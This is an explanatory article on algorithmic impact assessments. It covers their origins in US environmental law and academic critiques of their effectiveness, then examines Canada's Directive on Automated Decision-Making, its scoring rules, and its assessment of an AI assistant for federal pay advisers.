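# Algorithmic impact assessments for generative AI products

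## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and where the idea came from

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), also called an AI impact assessment, is a structured written examination of the effects that an automated system is likely to have on people. An organisation carries it out before using the system, to help decide whether and how to go ahead, and revises it as the system changes. The practice developed around programs that score or sort people, such as those that rank job applicants. Governments and companies now also apply it to language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. They also assess products built on these models, such as writing assistants that suggest, draft or rewrite a user's words.

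Supporters of AIAs hope that assessing products will make them better, but for a long time hardly anyone had studied whether it does. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) noted a lack of research on how, or even whether, AIAs would become effective. Canada already required its government agencies to complete them at the time.

Algorithmic impact assessments have no single format. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) examined 38 documents that gave practical guidance on assessing AI, selected from 181 found by searching academic databases and the web up to September 2021. Sixteen came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies and five from companies or industry groups. They ranged from short blog posts to elaborate manuals and spreadsheets of criteria.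 Stahl and colleagues found some convergence but no full agreement on content, structure or implementation. All 38 documents predate the first mass-market chatbots. For a general definition of impact assessment, the review uses one from the International Association for Impact Assessment, the professional body for this work in every field. Under that definition, the assessment must happen while there is "still an opportunity to modify" the proposal or abandon it.

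### The usual steps

Most templates (the forms or questionnaires that an assessment team fills in) follow roughly the same sequence. Suppose an employer wants a program that ranks job applications. The team first describes the system's purpose, what data it takes in, what it produces, who acts on the ranking, and how the employer chose people before. Then it lists the people the system affects, including the recruiters who will use it and the applicants, who will never see it. Among the applicants, the team identifies groups that might fare differently, such as older people or those with foreign degrees.

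Next the team writes down how each group could come to harm. A system can cause harm when it works well as well as when it makes mistakes, though the first kind of harm is easy to overlook. A face-recognition system can lead the police to arrest the wrong person by mistake, but it can also keep people away from a demonstration because it works well. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparison of impact assessments in several fields by a New York research institute, calls this the "specification dilemma". An accuracy test will find the mistaken arrest but won't show that people stayed away from the demonstration.

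The team rates the likelihood and severity of each harm, usually on a short scale, and compares the result with what would happen if the employer did not use the program. It then chooses mitigation measures, which make a harm less likely or less severe. For the ranking program, these might include dropping a data field or having a recruiter read every application near the cut-off. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether to proceed, change the plan or stop. The organisation publishes the assessment, or a summary, if the rules or its own policy require it. It reviews the assessment after launch, when it has evidence from real applicants about things the team could previously only guess at.

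Several other documents resemble an impact assessment. An audit tests a system against chosen criteria, such as whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men, and often happens after launch. The line between audits and impact assessments is blurry, and Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), thinks it more useful to look at what an exercise does than at what it is called. A model card is a record of how a developer built a model, kept with the model so that nobody accidentally reuses it in a risky way. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a whole system and what it found. A developer's assessment of catastrophic risk covers mass harm that a model's abilities might make possible, such as help with building a biological weapon, regardless of which product uses the model.

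### From environmental statements to algorithms

Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to study how a major proposed action would affect the environment and to report the results in an environmental impact statement. Courts applied the law to any project that needs federal money or a federal permit, so, as Selbst points out, private companies have been preparing these studies for as long as the government has.

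Data & Society describes one case that shows how the process works. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who sent fieldworkers to record the state of the air, soil and water, the endangered species and the archaeological remains. The consultants graded the expected damage by severity, recommended ways to reduce it, and compared Anadarko's plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which controlled the land, published the study, invited public comments, and issued the permit. Data & Society's account ends with the permit and mentions no change to the drilling plan.

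Other fields borrowed the format but changed who is accountable to whom. US federal agencies write privacy impact assessments when they launch or change a system that handles personal information. European data protection law requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Companies sometimes commission human rights impact assessments of their own operations, typically after something has gone wrong.

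| Assessment | Who is responsible for it | Who can demand changes | When | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental (US) | The company or agency behind the project | The agency that grants the permit | Before the permit | Yes, with a comment period |
| Privacy (US federal) | The agency that runs the system | No single body | Usually before launch | Yes |
| Data protection (EU) | The organisation that controls the data | The data protection authority | Before the data use begins | At the organisation's discretion |
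| Human rights | The company under study | The company itself | Usually afterwards | At the company's discretion |

Proposals to treat algorithms the same way appeared around 2016, when a group of researchers drafted a "social impact statement" with questions for developers to answer during design, before launch and after launch. AIAs got their name and much of their following from a version by the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre that studies the social effects of AI. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) was written for public agencies. Before acquiring an automated decision system, an agency would publish its definition of such systems and disclose the new system's purpose, reach and timetable. It would assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and say how it planned to address any problems it found. It would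 also plan how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. The public would then comment, people could challenge an inadequate assessment, and the agency would have to repeat the whole process periodically.

Doing this before purchase matters because an agency that has not signed the contract can still negotiate its terms or walk away. Reisman and colleagues also wanted the duty to cover systems that agencies get for free. The data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police as a gift, which made it less visible to the city council. The mayor's office declined to renew the arrangement because journalists had exposed it, and no impact assessment was involved.

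Reisman and colleagues credited environmental impact statements, the precedent for their scheme, with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public, but conceded that the statements had not solved environmental degradation. Their scheme suits a system with one job, such as scoring defendants, better than a general-purpose system, whose users decide what to use it for. An agency buying a writing assistant, for example, cannot list in advance everything its staff will ask for.

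### A duty to look and a duty to avoid

NEPA imposes a procedural duty. The agency must examine and record the harm its action would cause, but it may then go ahead. A substantive duty would require the agency to avoid the harm, or at least keep it below some limit.

The US Supreme Court restated the point in 2025, in a dispute over the Uinta Basin Railway. A federal appeals court had thrown out the railway's approval because the responsible agency had not fully examined the foreseeable effects, including those of other projects upstream and downstream of the line. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 (Kranz and Perls, 2025). *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*, from the National Agricultural Law Center, reports that the justices called NEPA a purely procedural statute that does not "mandate particular results". They also told judges to defer to agencies on how much to examine,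 according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025).

Procedural duties can still have force. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which welcomes the 2025 ruling, complains that some lower courts had for decades turned NEPA's paperwork into a powerful weapon against big infrastructure projects. If that complaint is right, a duty only to study environmental effects did stop projects from being built, because opponents could sue over the quality of the study. An AIA requirement that gives nobody the right to sue does not give opponents that power, and the ruling has weakened it even for environmental statements.

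Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2019, argues for the substantive kind. She worries that without a commitment to definite principles, an assessment becomes a mere procedure that the interests it should restrain can capture. Her proposed "human impact statement" for companies therefore begins with a commitment to fairness and accountability, modelled on a California environmental law that calls for the fair treatment of people of all races, cultures and incomes. The company would identify the groups at risk, study how statistical errors affect each one, look for less discriminatory alternatives, and then have to explain why it preferred its chosen design. Someone other than the programmers would be responsible for compliance.

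Katyal's proposal is less binding than the word "substantive" suggests. She offers it as self-regulation, so a company that broke its commitment would mostly face embarrassment, and she turns to legal protection for whistleblowers to compensate for this weak enforcement. On the Supreme Court's reading of NEPA, environmental impact statements only inform decision-makers, just as the "racial impact statements" that some US states prepare on criminal justice bills only inform legislators. Katyal's contrast between the two is therefore partly wrong, because she writes that environmental statements require certain actions in response to an adverse finding.

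There is also a reasonable case for requiring AIAs before writing stricter rules. To forbid a harm, legislators must be able to say what the harm is and which design choices produce it. Selbst argues that the public does not yet know this about algorithms, and that rules written without the information AIAs would generate would be only partly informed. He admits that waiting is risky, because reformers may get only one chance at legislation and use it to require paperwork. He also accepts that stricter rules may be right from the start for some uses, such as face recognition.

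### Why an assessment might change nothing

According to Selbst, AIAs have two aims. The first is to get the people who build a system to think about its social effects early, while the system is still easy to change. The second is to create a record of what they decided and why, so that regulators and researchers can learn from it.

He expects companies to undermine early attention. Only the company knows its system well enough to assess it, so any law must leave it some discretion, and a company that fears liability and wants profit will use that discretion to do as little as it can. He concludes that early attention will improve products only in organisations that act out of social obligation and would do more than the law requires anyway. He is more hopeful about the record because it does not depend on full compliance. Outsiders still learn from incomplete documents, and the habit of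 writing them may slowly change how engineers work.

The record's value depends on the questions. Selbst prefers open-ended ones, so he finds Canada's scored questionnaire for government systems less useful than the environmental model. If a developer only answers "yes" when asked whether a hiring program uses personal data, a later reader learns almost nothing, but an explanation of which data the developers chose, what else they considered and what they expected to happen might show where a bias came from. Selbst illustrates the danger of fixed questions with a satirical paper in which a fictional algorithm for grinding old people into food passes the usual checks for fairness, accountability and transparency, because none of them covers whether the algorithm's purpose is acceptable.

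He seems a little too optimistic about the record. The fear of liability that discourages redesign ought to discourage candour too, because an opponent in court can obtain the documents. Outsiders also learn nothing from a record they never see, as is usually the case with a European DPIA.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) define an impact as something institutions have agreed to measure as a stand-in for harm to people. With a hiring program, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that a particular woman does not get the job. When the Californian city of Menlo Park considered a large development in 2016, its consultants converted school quality and street safety into effects on the city budget. This made the two comparable but left out any aspect of a school that does not show up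 in a budget. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues belong to the same circle as Watkins and colleagues and the team behind *Assembling Accountability*, so the three works amount to one argument rather than three independent ones.

The impacts an assessment measures are stand-ins for harm, and they can differ greatly from the harm itself. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of exposure limits for lead, which were based on risk assessments but which later research linked to cognitive and behavioural damage in children. An organisation can reduce its measured impact while the harm continues.

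The other half of their argument, about power, is that an assessment produces accountability only if the organisation submits it to an accountability forum. This is a body that the organisation must answer to and that can demand changes, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer. A company that judges its own assessment has no such forum. It may come to decide for itself what the rules mean, and eventually treat having done an assessment as a complete answer.

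Metcalf and colleagues' main example is Facebook in Myanmar. In 2018 the company had a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, assess its effect on human rights in the country, after critics had accused it of a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The report found "actual impact" on rights such as security and privacy but did not mention the refugee crisis. No outside body had the power to order a remedy, and Metcalf and colleagues say that Facebook faced no firm consequences. Facebook did remove pages and accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including that of its commander-in-chief. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the removals to public pressure and the assessment together, but their account doesn't show how much each contributed.

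A second case in the same paper doesn't fit a strict version of the theory. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and colleagues tested commercial face-analysis systems and published how much worse they did on darker-skinned women. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini compared the systems named in the project with others that had not been named, and the named ones were significantly less biased. The project was an outside audit with no regulator behind it and no access to the companies' code, but it appears to have changed products. The theory still holds if "compel" is taken literally, because nobody can force a company to respond without a forum, even though bad publicity sometimes prompts a response.

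### What older assessments in government achieved

Governments have assessed their own policies for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what to expect from algorithmic impact assessments. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviews research on environmental, equality, health, regulatory and rural assessments, mainly in Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden and Wales. Much of that research is old, and the review warns that academics find it easier to criticise than to praise, so the research probably makes the assessments look worse than they are.

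A recurring complaint about regulatory assessments is that officials do them too late. One study of British assessments from 2005 to 2007 found so little analysis of alternatives that most seemed to have started after an option had been chosen. Researchers also found late starts in Germany, Sweden and the European Union. In 2020 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reported that Dutch officials tended to complete their template late, leaving little room to consider other options.

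The other complaint is that people treat assessments as a formality. Swedish officials carried out almost 10,000 regulatory assessments over five years in the mid-2000s, the great majority only a few sentences long. Such short assessments weaken the case for Selbst's documentary record as well as for early attention. In a closer study of 31 British and European Union assessments, researchers classed 16 as perfunctory in at least some respect and 13 as political, meaning that officials used them to control the bureaucracy or manage a conflict. Thirteen helped officials understand the problem (an assessment could fall into more than one class). These were public bodies with no product to sell, so the profit motive cannot fully explain perfunctory assessments.

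A study of 47 health impact assessments in Australia and New Zealand found better results, with many leading to changes in practice. In Ireland, lawsuits over poor environmental assessments of plans, together with an active environmental agency, drew more sectors into the process and made them more open to it. The Irish case roughly fits what Metcalf and colleagues would predict, since both a court and a regulator provided oversight.

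The most useful tool in the Scottish review comes from a 2007 study of health assessments by the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, which distinguishes whether the decision changed from whether the decision-makers took proper account of the health findings. If both happened, the assessment was directly effective. If the decision-makers considered the findings and gave reasons for not following them, it had a weaker, general effect. A decision can also match the assessment's advice because officials were going to make it anyway, which the Observatory calls "opportunistic" effectiveness. Of the 54 policy assessments it examined, only half reached the decision-makers.

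### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence that an assessment of an AI product worked comes in three kinds, which differ considerably in strength. The easiest to collect is evidence of what people think, gathered through interviews or questionnaires. For example, some Dutch civil servants told interviewers that assessing their policies for effects on women and men had been an eye-opener, although resentment and irritation were more common. Such evidence doesn't show whether anyone acted on the assessment.

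Evidence of what people plan to do is usually in the assessment's list of mitigation measures. A plan is firmer than a change of mind, especially if it names a person and a date, but a team under deadline can still let it lapse without anyone outside noticing.

Evidence that an assessment changed the product itself is the hardest to get. The change may be to the product's features, defaults, data or scope, or it may be a decision not to build or use the product, but it must be traceable to the assessment. A before-and-after comparison is not enough, because products also change for other reasons, such as complaints, lawsuits, competitors and newer models. A dated record helps if it shows that the assessors identified the problem before the change and gives no sign that the team had already decided to fix it. A comparison with a similar product that nobody assessed is better still. Cancelled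 products are especially hard to count, since a company that drops an idea has little reason to publish the assessment that led to the decision.

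## Canada's scored questionnaire for government systems

Since April 2020, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to complete algorithmic impact assessments. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that sets management rules for departments. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An administrative decision is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a permit, a benefit or entry to the country. Before using such a system, the department fills in an online questionnaire, which produces a score. The score sets the system's impact level, from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact), and the level determines which safeguards the department must provide.

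Canada's directive goes further than the procedural duty in American environmental law because the assessment can force a design change. If a department's system reaches Level III, a human must make the final decision, even if the department had planned to automate it completely. The directive still falls short of a full duty to avoid harm, since it bans no system and sets no limit on harm.

### Questions and points

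On 28 May 2026 the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers to a separate score of at most 77.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the department describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | Its reasons for automating, the people it serves, its legal authority |
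| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who built it, who answers for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether the system can explain its outputs, whether it learns during use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, equality, dignity, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, checks for bias and accuracy |
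| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the team consulted, when, and what concerns they raised |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, ways to challenge a decision, privacy |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

A system can score more points for its data than for all its possible effects on people's rights, health and income. Questions about data are probably attractive partly because a team can look up the answers. It can check whether a database holds personal information, but it has to estimate how a wrong refusal would affect an applicant's dignity. The kind of decision matters a great deal to the applicant but accounts for less than 5% of the available points. The impact questions also reflect some of what is at stake.

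The tool converts the score to a percentage of the maximum. A system that scores up to 25% is Level I, one that scores 26% to 50% is Level II, one that scores 51% to 75% is Level III, and one above 75% is Level IV.

### What each level requires

The duties in the 2023 text of the directive rise with the level, though not all at the same point:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
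| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice in every channel the service uses | The same, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| Human involvement | None needed | None needed | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Explanation | A general explanation of common results, published | Reasons to each person who is refused a benefit or service or faces regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
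| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

At every level, a department must also consult its lawyers before developing the system, test and monitor the results, and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft circulated for consultation in November 2024, proposed extending public notice to Level I and requiring the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program to approve systems at Levels I and II. The final version does not follow the draft's numbering, so the draft is a better guide to what officials wanted than to the exact rules they adopted.

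The numbers of reviewers in the table match those in the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which follows the newer numbering. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience, and the government suggests allowing one to three months for a review. They first check the department's answers against its documents to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new form, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. They then examine the data, the model, and the arrangements for fairness, privacy and security, and report minor issues and major ones, which often call for substantial changes before launch.

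Peer review gives an outsider a chance to change the product, but the reviewer cannot require changes. The reviewer's report goes to the assistant deputy minister whose program will use the system. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. It also prepares a response listing the corrections it has made or promised. This response is the document most likely to show whether the review changed anything, but the government encourages rather than requires the department to publish it.

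### When departments complete and publish the form

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, preferably with a team that includes people who know the service, the data and the technology. The first score gives an early estimate of the safeguards the team will have to build. The department completes the form again shortly before the system launches, to check that the answers match what the team built. It publishes this second version, in English and French, on the government's open-data website. Afterwards it must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

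Only the final version of the form has to be public, so the published form usually describes a finished system without showing what the department had planned before it answered the questions. The first and final versions together would be unusually good evidence of how the design changed. If the first described a system that refused applications automatically and the final one described a system that passed doubtful cases to an official, a reader could see the change and look for the reason.

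### What the scoring rule rewards

Suppose a department wants a program that recommends which applicants should receive a home-repair grant. Its team answers the risk questions, and the program scores 90 out of 169 points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III.

If the team's mitigation answers earn at least 62 of the 77 available points (80%), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Here the deduction is 13.5 points, which lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the program to Level II. Under the 2023 duties, the department then no longer has to leave the final decision to a human or get the deputy head's approval, even though the grant, the applicants and the program's recommendations may be the same.

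A team gets the full deduction if it scores at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, and no deduction otherwise. The score therefore gives a team just short of 62 a strong reason to add one more safeguard, but no reason to add any after that. The points are also interchangeable, so a team can make up for a low score on one question with points from others. Consultation is worth only 10 points, and a team that scored nothing for it could still get the full deduction with five points to spare.

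In most cases the deduction does not change a system's level. It moves a system from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between 51% and about 59%, and from Level IV to Level III only if the raw score is between 76% and about 88%. Mitigation cannot bring a system with a raw score of 65% below Level III. The best defence of the rule is that its effect is limited in this way and that it gives teams a reason to do privacy and record-keeping work they might otherwise put off.

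For systems near a boundary between levels, though, this looks like a poor trade. The department gets credit for safeguards such as audit trails, and in return it avoids a different safeguard, having a human make the decision. An audit trail helps an official find out afterwards why a family lost its grant, but it does not help anyone notice the mistake before the refusal goes out. The Government of Canada states that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not lower the level, and that only a new assessment can change it. That is a small obstacle, since every department has to complete the form again before launch.

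The instruction for unknown answers is harder to defend. A team that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team that isn't sure whether its system keeps an audit trail gets no credit for one, but for risk questions it treats unknown risks as absent. If the grant program's team could not answer questions worth six of its 90 points, the program would score 84, just under 50%, and fall in Level II without any deduction for mitigation.

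The instruction may exist to let teams finish the form early in a project, before they have settled many of the details. The second form should then correct the score, but some gaps remain at launch. A department that buys a language model may never learn what text the vendor trained it on, and the lowest-scoring answer is then published. Teams also have no incentive to look for information that would raise their score. Peer reviewers should catch the most serious gaps, but a system doesn't need a peer review if those gaps keep it in Level I.

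### Whether the directive covers a writing assistant

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives five tests, and a system must meet all of them:

- A department uses it. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has changed it significantly since then.
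- It plays some part in an administrative decision.
- It replaces or assists human judgment. A program that only applies an age limit written in a regulation does not.
- It is in use and affects real people. A pilot counts if its outputs contribute to decisions about them.

A language-model writing assistant that a department installs today for all its staff meets the tests on the user, the date and real use. Whether it meets the other two depends on what officials do with it. The government says the directive does not cover drafting documents, brainstorming or research, because these do not affect anyone's rights or interests. It says the directive does cover a summary of a client's information that officers use to decide whether the client is eligible for a program, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. Both are covered even if an officer makes the final decision.

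The same assistant can therefore fall inside or outside the directive depending on how an official uses it. Asking it to tighten a speech is drafting, which falls outside. Pasting in an application for a disability benefit and asking for the main points is one of the uses the government lists as covered. With a general-purpose system, only the official's prompt changes between these uses, whereas a similar change in an ordinary system would usually involve new software or a new contract, and somebody would notice that the department needed a new assessment.

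It is less clear whether the directive covers refusal letters. Suppose an officer has decided to reject an application and asks the assistant to write the letter. The government's list of exclusions includes drafting, and the officer made the decision before using the assistant. But the applicant will rely on the reasons in the letter to challenge the refusal, and if the assistant supplies a reason the officer had not considered, it has begun to take part in the judgment. By the guide's own reasoning, the directive probably covers this use, though an official could reasonably conclude from the word "drafting" that it does not.

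The government's advice on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) leaves the question open. In slides about its generative AI guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that their use of these tools must comply with the directive "where applicable". The 2024 edition of the guide (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2024) stresses the importance of involving lawyers, privacy and security experts and the government's chief information officer before using the tools to deliver services. The Government of Canada's *Generative AI in your daily work* lists drafting speaking notes and editing for plain language among the possible uses for individual officials, and tells them never to enter personal information into public tools. That warning should keep benefit applications out of a free chatbot, but it does not cover an assistant that the department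 runs itself.

Departments have separate instructions for one widely available assistant, Microsoft Copilot. Since February 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice* (2025) has set out how the people who manage office computers should configure it, if their institution chooses to offer it. The Secretariat may audit which institutions have switched it on, but such an audit would not show whether benefits officers were using Copilot to summarise applications.

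A department could deal with this by assessing the assistant for casework and blocking client files everywhere else. It could also complete the form voluntarily, which the government invites departments to consider for systems outside the directive. The pay offices' form for an AI assistant shows that departments sometimes apply the questionnaire to language-model products. Without such a step, a department can install an assistant for drafting, correctly conclude that drafting needs no assessment, and never examine a use that does need one.

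### Published assessments and the AI register

Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, more than four years after the deadline for compliance. That seems few for a government of this size, but no public list shows how many of their systems met all five tests, so it is unclear whether departments were ignoring the directive.

The closest thing to such a list is the federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 organisations. About 39% of the systems were in use and 44% were in development. The most common technologies were language processing, language models and generative AI. About 21% of the systems (roughly 88) used personal information, and the entries for another 24% did not specify the data.

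Dividing 22 by 409, or by 88, would not give a valid compliance rate, because the register is more than a year newer than the count of assessments. The register also includes unfinished systems and systems from bodies outside the directive, such as the Canada Revenue Agency's tool for detecting fraudulent transactions. Das and colleagues say each entry covers the system's users, status, data, developer and intended results, but they mention no field for its impact level or for a link to its assessment, the kind of field that would let anyone check compliance quickly.

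They also found that 86% of the systems serve internal purposes. These systems can still affect decisions about the public, because the officials who decide on applications are internal users too. The employment department has a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications under the Temporary Foreign Worker Program. Another picks out employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. Both seem to do work that the scope guide covers, though each would also have to pass the tests on date and actual use. A chatbot that answers the public's questions by pointing them to a government website is outside the directive, even though it deals with the public directly.

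Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as a reliable tool and leaves out the people who have to make it work. Entries rarely explain how officials learn to interpret a system's outputs or notice its failures, and many contain nothing about errors or limits. They call the result "visibility without contestability", meaning that the public learns a system exists but gets little information it could use to challenge it. They studied the register's wording, not the systems in operation, so they cannot show that the training or checks are missing in practice.

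The criticism is somewhat unfair where the directive applies, because the published impact assessment is supposed to include much of this information. It is much stronger for general assistants. The broadcasting regulator built CANChat, a chatbot based on language models, and several other departments have adopted or adapted it. If officials use it only for drafting and research, no department has to assess it, and the register entry may be all that the public sees. Many of the internal chatbots and generative AI platforms in the register are certified for "Protected B" material, the government's label for moderately sensitive information. On those systems, security rules may not stop an official from pasting in a client's file.

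The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* calls the register a "Minimum Viable Product", a software term for a first version with only the essential features. Adding each system's impact level and a link to its assessment would be a modest improvement. If a system has no assessment, the department could explain why.

The government enforces the directive internally. The Secretariat's chief information officer oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board can impose any consequence that the law on federal finances allows. At Level IV the Board must also approve the system, so it acts as an accountability forum that can refuse. At Level III the approval comes from the head of the department that wants the system. A person can challenge a bad decision they receive, but the directive creates no separate right to challenge a poor assessment.

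### How officials have changed the tool

Officials have revised the directive several times to address what they saw as weaknesses. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended that departments explain why they want to automate, publish at least a summary of each peer review, and publish the assessment before the system goes into use. The 2023 directive requires both publications, and the questionnaire now has a section on reasons for automation. These changes partly answer Selbst's objection that closed questions teach outsiders very little. A department that has to explain its reasons also has to consider, at least briefly, whether it needs the system. In the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the chief information officer announced the changes and said they would reinforce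 transparency and accountability.

The Secretariat has since written a guide to completing the form. The guide is meant to improve the consistency and quality of the answers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Consistency matters because two teams that read a question differently could assign the same system different levels and so give it different safeguards.

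Under the draft of the 2025 amendments, departments that launched a system would have to keep a record of complaints, unexpected effects and occasions when an official overrode it, and use the record to find and correct problems. Before launch, each department would send the Secretariat a summary of how its use of the system was fair and effective, and the Secretariat would publish an annual summary of departments' reporting. The record would come closer than any other revision to showing whether these rules had led anyone to improve a system, but the draft did not require departments to publish it.

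## An AI assistant in Canada's pay offices

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, published in April 2024, covers an AI assistant for the offices that pay federal employees. The assistant compares an employee's pay case with the rules that apply and writes a summary with advice. A compensation adviser, the official who handles the case, reads the advice and decides what to do. The department published a second version of the assessment in August 2024, so readers can compare the two, which is rarely possible with Canadian assessments.

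### The pay backlog

The assistant exists because of Phoenix, a federal payroll system launched in 2016. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, describes the system's history. In a single reform, the government replaced a 40-year-old payroll system and moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Overtime, shift work, acting pay and transfers between departments caused problems, and unprocessed transactions piled up until January 2018. On 25 March 2026 the Pay Centre still had 206,000 transactions waiting, including 92,000 that were more than a year old. The total was 412,000 lower than at the peak. The government plans to replace Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce, starting with three organisations in 2027–28.

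The department began with acting cases more than 365 days old. An employee who temporarily fills a more senior job is entitled to that job's pay, and an adviser must work out the rate from a collective agreement. In consultations that began in October 2023, advisers told the department that looking up information by hand was a main obstacle to clearing old cases. The assistant is supposed to find this information for them. If an employee's record shows a salary that doesn't match the agreement for an AS-03, a federal job classification, the assistant points out the difference. It can also tell the adviser when to start deducting union dues for someone who joined mid-month.

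### What kind of model it uses

The department does not name the model, its version or its supplier in either form. It ticked four capabilities, including "content generation" and image recognition, though nothing in its description of the assistant involves pictures. It explains the system by comparing the algorithms to a recipe whose steps the AI follows in order, which sounds more like conventional software than a language model.

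Other documents indicate that the assistant very likely uses a language model. In October 2024, a Public Services and Procurement Canada page with the keyword "generative" described what appears to be the same tool, by then called the Virtual Assistant, as offering "natural language conversations with document references". The assistant probably combines a language model with a search of approved documents and uses ordinary code to fetch the pay records, but the department has not confirmed this.

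The type of model affects at least two of the answers. The department chose "Your institution" when asked who collected the data used to train the system. The developer of a large language model trains it mostly on text that no pay office collected, so the answer probably refers to material the department added later. The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava'* reported that compensation advisers had trained the assistant for a year, which may mean they tested it and corrected its answers. The department also answered "No" when asked whether the process would be difficult to interpret or explain. That answer would be reasonable for a fixed set of steps, but it is a poor one for a language model, because even the model's developers cannot fully trace why it produced a given sentence.

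The department has named one AI product that it tried, a free, open-source tool called mPersona. In May 2024 Public Services and Procurement Canada (2024) confirmed that compensation officers had briefly tested it, using only public documents such as collective agreements. The department ended the arrangement after learning that the official it was dealing with at another agency had an undisclosed connection to the company behind the tool. It also said that it had gathered enough information from the test. It has not said whether mPersona was part of the assistant in the April form. This is a documented decision to stop using an AI product, but the department did not attribute it to an impact assessment, and press reports had already questioned the test. The form has no question that would have revealed the conflict of interest.

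### How the answers produced Level II

The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, an older one than the 2026 tool, with different questions and points. Both versions of the assessment have a raw impact score of 54. These are the risk answers that earned the most points, with a few that earned little or nothing:

| Question (shortened) | Answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the system make assessments that require judgement or discretion? | Yes | 4 |
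| Does it use personal information? | Yes | 4 |
| Does it use data from several sources? | Yes | 4 |
| Does it need data from an internet- or telephone-connected device? | Yes | 4 |
| Does it interface with other IT systems? | Yes | 4 |
| Does it analyse images and videos? | Yes | 4 |
| Is the area under intense public scrutiny? | Yes | 3 |
| Are the clients particularly vulnerable? | Yes | 3 |
| How sensitive is the input data? | Protected B or C | 3 |
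| How will decisions affect people's economic interests? | Little to no impact | 1 |
| Are the stakes of the decisions very high? | No | 0 |
| Is the algorithm a trade secret? | No | 0 |
| Will the process be difficult to interpret or explain? | No | 0 |

Questions about data account for 31 of the 54 points. The questions about the effects of decisions, including how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them, account for only nine.

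Some of the nine are hard to take seriously. The department expected a system that advises on people's pay to have almost no effect on their economic interests. In its explanation, it mentioned cost savings and faster resolution of cases, but not that someone could be paid the wrong amount. Since October 2021, the department has tried harder to recover money from employees it overpaid, so an employee who is overpaid because of bad advice could end up owing the government money. The department's best defence, which it gave under reversibility, is that an adviser can amend an incorrect transaction.

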